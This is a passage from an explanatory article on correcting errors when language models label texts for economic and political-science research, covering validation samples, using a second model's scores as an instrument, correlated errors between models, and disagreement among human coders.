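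Samples of 125 bills gave similar results, but the bills' descriptions are short. At half an hour per call, one person would need about 125 hours to read 250 earnings calls. That is a lot of time, though much less than reading all 1,946 calls in Boustanifar and Mansouri's sample would take.

The correction also makes it harder to get a convenient result by trying different models and prompts, because once corrected, they all estimate the same quantity. The estimates still differ by chance, so the researcher should choose the model before seeing any of them.

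### When the validation sample isn't random

Texts in a validation sample can have different chances of selection, as long as those chances are known and none is zero. A researcher might have people read half of the long calls and a tenth of the short ones, then give each long call a weight of 2 and each short one a weight of 10. If people read only short calls because they are quicker to read, they will miss the errors specific to long calls. In the example above, the correction might then leave most of the false difference in place.

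Correcting scoring errors is harder when human scores exist only for other texts, such as calls from another country or decade. In *Measurement Without Random Validation Samples*, a lecture at the National Bureau of Economic Research, Dell and Rambachan (2026) explain that the researcher then has to assume that something stays the same in both sets of texts. There are two possible assumptions, which can't both be true except in special cases.

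A calculation shows how much this choice can matter. Suppose half of the companies in the older calls planned cuts. The model flagged 80 percent of those companies and 20 percent of the others, so 80 percent of the companies it flagged had planned cuts. In the new calls, the model flags 32 percent of companies.

- If the model still flags 80 percent of companies with cuts and 20 percent of the others, then 20 percent of companies plan cuts (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32).
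- If 80 percent of flagged companies and 20 percent of unflagged ones still plan cuts, then 39 percent do (0.32 × 0.8 + 0.68 × 0.2 = 0.39).

The first assumption seems more natural for earnings calls, since a company's plans shape what its managers say. It fails if managers now announce cuts in vaguer language. Even a few dozen human scores from the new calls would help decide between 20 and 39 percent.

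### Can a second model replace the human scores?

Espinal Maya (2026), in *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed*, argues that disagreement between models behaves like ordinary noise, so a second model's score can correct for it. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how much AI could help with each of 18,796 work tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4 rated about a fifth of them again. Espinal Maya averaged the ratings by occupation and related them to wages, using Sonnet's scores as an instrument for Haiku's:

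corrected slope = Cov(score B, outcome) / Cov(score B, score A)

If the two models' errors are independent, they don't contribute to the covariance between their scores. In the example with a construct variance of 1.0 and an error variance of 0.6, the corrected slope is 1 / 1 instead of 1 / 1.6.

The correction raised the slope for wages from 0.080 to 0.100, as expected, but in the same regression it lowered the coefficient on the score multiplied by another variable from 0.048 to 0.041. This can happen when a regression has two related variables with errors, so it doesn't disprove the method. But an estimate of that coefficient made without language models is 0.234, which contradicts the paper's claim that the corrected results are consistent with that estimate.

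#### Are the models' errors independent?

If the models share part of their error, the correction is incomplete. When 0.3 of the 0.6 error variance is shared, the slope rises only to 1 / 1.3 = 0.77, which is still closer to the true value of 1 than the uncorrected 0.63. But if the shared error is also related to the outcome, the correction can move the estimate further from the truth. With a true slope of 0 and C = 0.3, the uncorrected estimate is 0.19 and the corrected one is 0.3 / 1.3 = 0.23.

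Espinal Maya considers the scores' errors unrelated to wages because the prompt never mentions pay. This isn't convincing, since a model can still associate a task with well-paid work.

His own figures also cast doubt on independence. On 114 tasks, Haiku's scores correlated at 0.77 with Sonnet's and at 0.41 with those of GPT-4o-mini, while Sonnet's and GPT-4o-mini's correlated at 0.31. If all three models' errors were independent, the share of Haiku's variance that comes from the construct would be

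0.77 × 0.41 / 0.31 = 1.02

A share can't be greater than 1. With so few tasks, the excess could be chance, but even a share of 1 would mean that Haiku's scores had no errors to correct. The two Claude models more likely share errors. Espinal Maya nevertheless recommends models from the same family because their scores agree more closely, although shared errors would also produce this agreement.

Direct tests also reject the assumption that errors are independent. Dell and Rambachan treated human labels as correct and measured how far the errors from each pair of prompts for the same model departed from independence. The departure was 3 to 6 times the threshold for statistical significance on the bills, and 8 to 20 times the threshold on speeches about immigration. Errors were also strongly correlated between different models. Gun compared twelve models from nine developers on 500 documents,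 using a more capable model's answers as the reference. In the median pair, both models differed from the reference on the same document 5.5 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Some of the reference answers were wrong, but correcting the mistakes he found barely changed the figure.

Adding more models doesn't solve the problem. If three models make independent errors on yes-or-no labels, a researcher can calculate each model's error rates and the true share of "yes" without any human labels, because there are seven observed frequencies and seven unknowns. Gun fitted a statistical model of this kind to his four sets of labels. It estimated that a report had a less than 0.01 percent chance of containing a limit if all four models had labeled it negative, but reading a sample of those reports in full suggested about 5 percent.

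A second model's score therefore helps correct for random error, as would repeated runs of one model. For shared errors, Dell and Rambachan suggest calculating a range of possible results instead of a single corrected one. The researcher assumes that the models' errors overlap about as much as they do on standard AI tests, then reports how much larger the overlap would have to be to overturn the conclusion. This is more defensible than assuming the errors are independent, but those tests mostly involve exam questions and programming, and models may share more or fewer errors when they score earnings calls.

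### What if human coders disagree too?

A validation sample corrects the model's scores towards the human ones, so it helps only if the human scores are better. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, question whether human scores are better. They took yes-or-no labeling tasks from 14 published political science studies, such as deciding whether a text is about taxes or gun control. Three doctoral students and 13 language models labeled 100 texts per study with the same instructions. The table shows their agreement on a measure similar to kappa.

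| | Students with each other | Models with students |
|---|---|---|
| Seven studies with higher agreement | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| Seven studies with lower agreement | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

The figures for the models leave out Mistral 7B, the oldest, which did worse. People and models also had trouble with the same texts. In the first group of studies, the models agreed with one student on 89 percent of texts when the other two students agreed with each other, and on 66 percent when they didn't.

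Nakamura and colleagues conclude that there is little reason to prefer human labels on grounds of quality. But the students had no training and didn't discuss their disagreements, so a trained team would probably have done better. In one study, clearer instructions alone raised the students' agreement from 0.27 to 0.64.

Similar agreement also doesn't guarantee similar regression results. A model and a student could each mislabel 15 percent of speeches, but if the student's mistakes are spread evenly across parties and the model's are all in one party's speeches, only the model's labels would create a false difference between the parties. Comparing labels therefore can't show whether the 14 studies' conclusions would hold with model labels.

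For texts that have no single correct label, Nakamura and colleagues propose calculating the result twice, once with all the ambiguous texts labeled "no" and once with all of them labeled "yes". Suppose 30 percent of one party's speeches are clearly emotional and another 10 percent are ambiguous. For the other party, the figures are 20 and 6 percent. The first party's share is then between 30 and 40 percent and the second's between 20 and 26 percent, so the first party's share is 4 to 20 points higher. If 20 percent of each party's speeches were ambiguous, the difference could be anywhere from −10 to +30 points.

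To avoid reading every text, the researchers use disagreement between models to estimate which texts are ambiguous, and have people check a random sample. The sample is essential because models can agree on a text that people would find ambiguous.

Random mistakes by human coders matter less when the score is the outcome, because they average out in the correction. When the score is the explanatory variable, they again attenuate the slope. If human errors add 0.2 to a construct variance of 1.0, the corrected slope is 1 / 1.2 = 0.83 instead of 1. *Correcting Toward the Wrong Target* proposes using a second, independent human rater. As in the correction with two models, the covariance between the two raters' scores is free of their errors if those errors are independent. The raters should therefore score the texts separately and record their scores before discussing disagreements.
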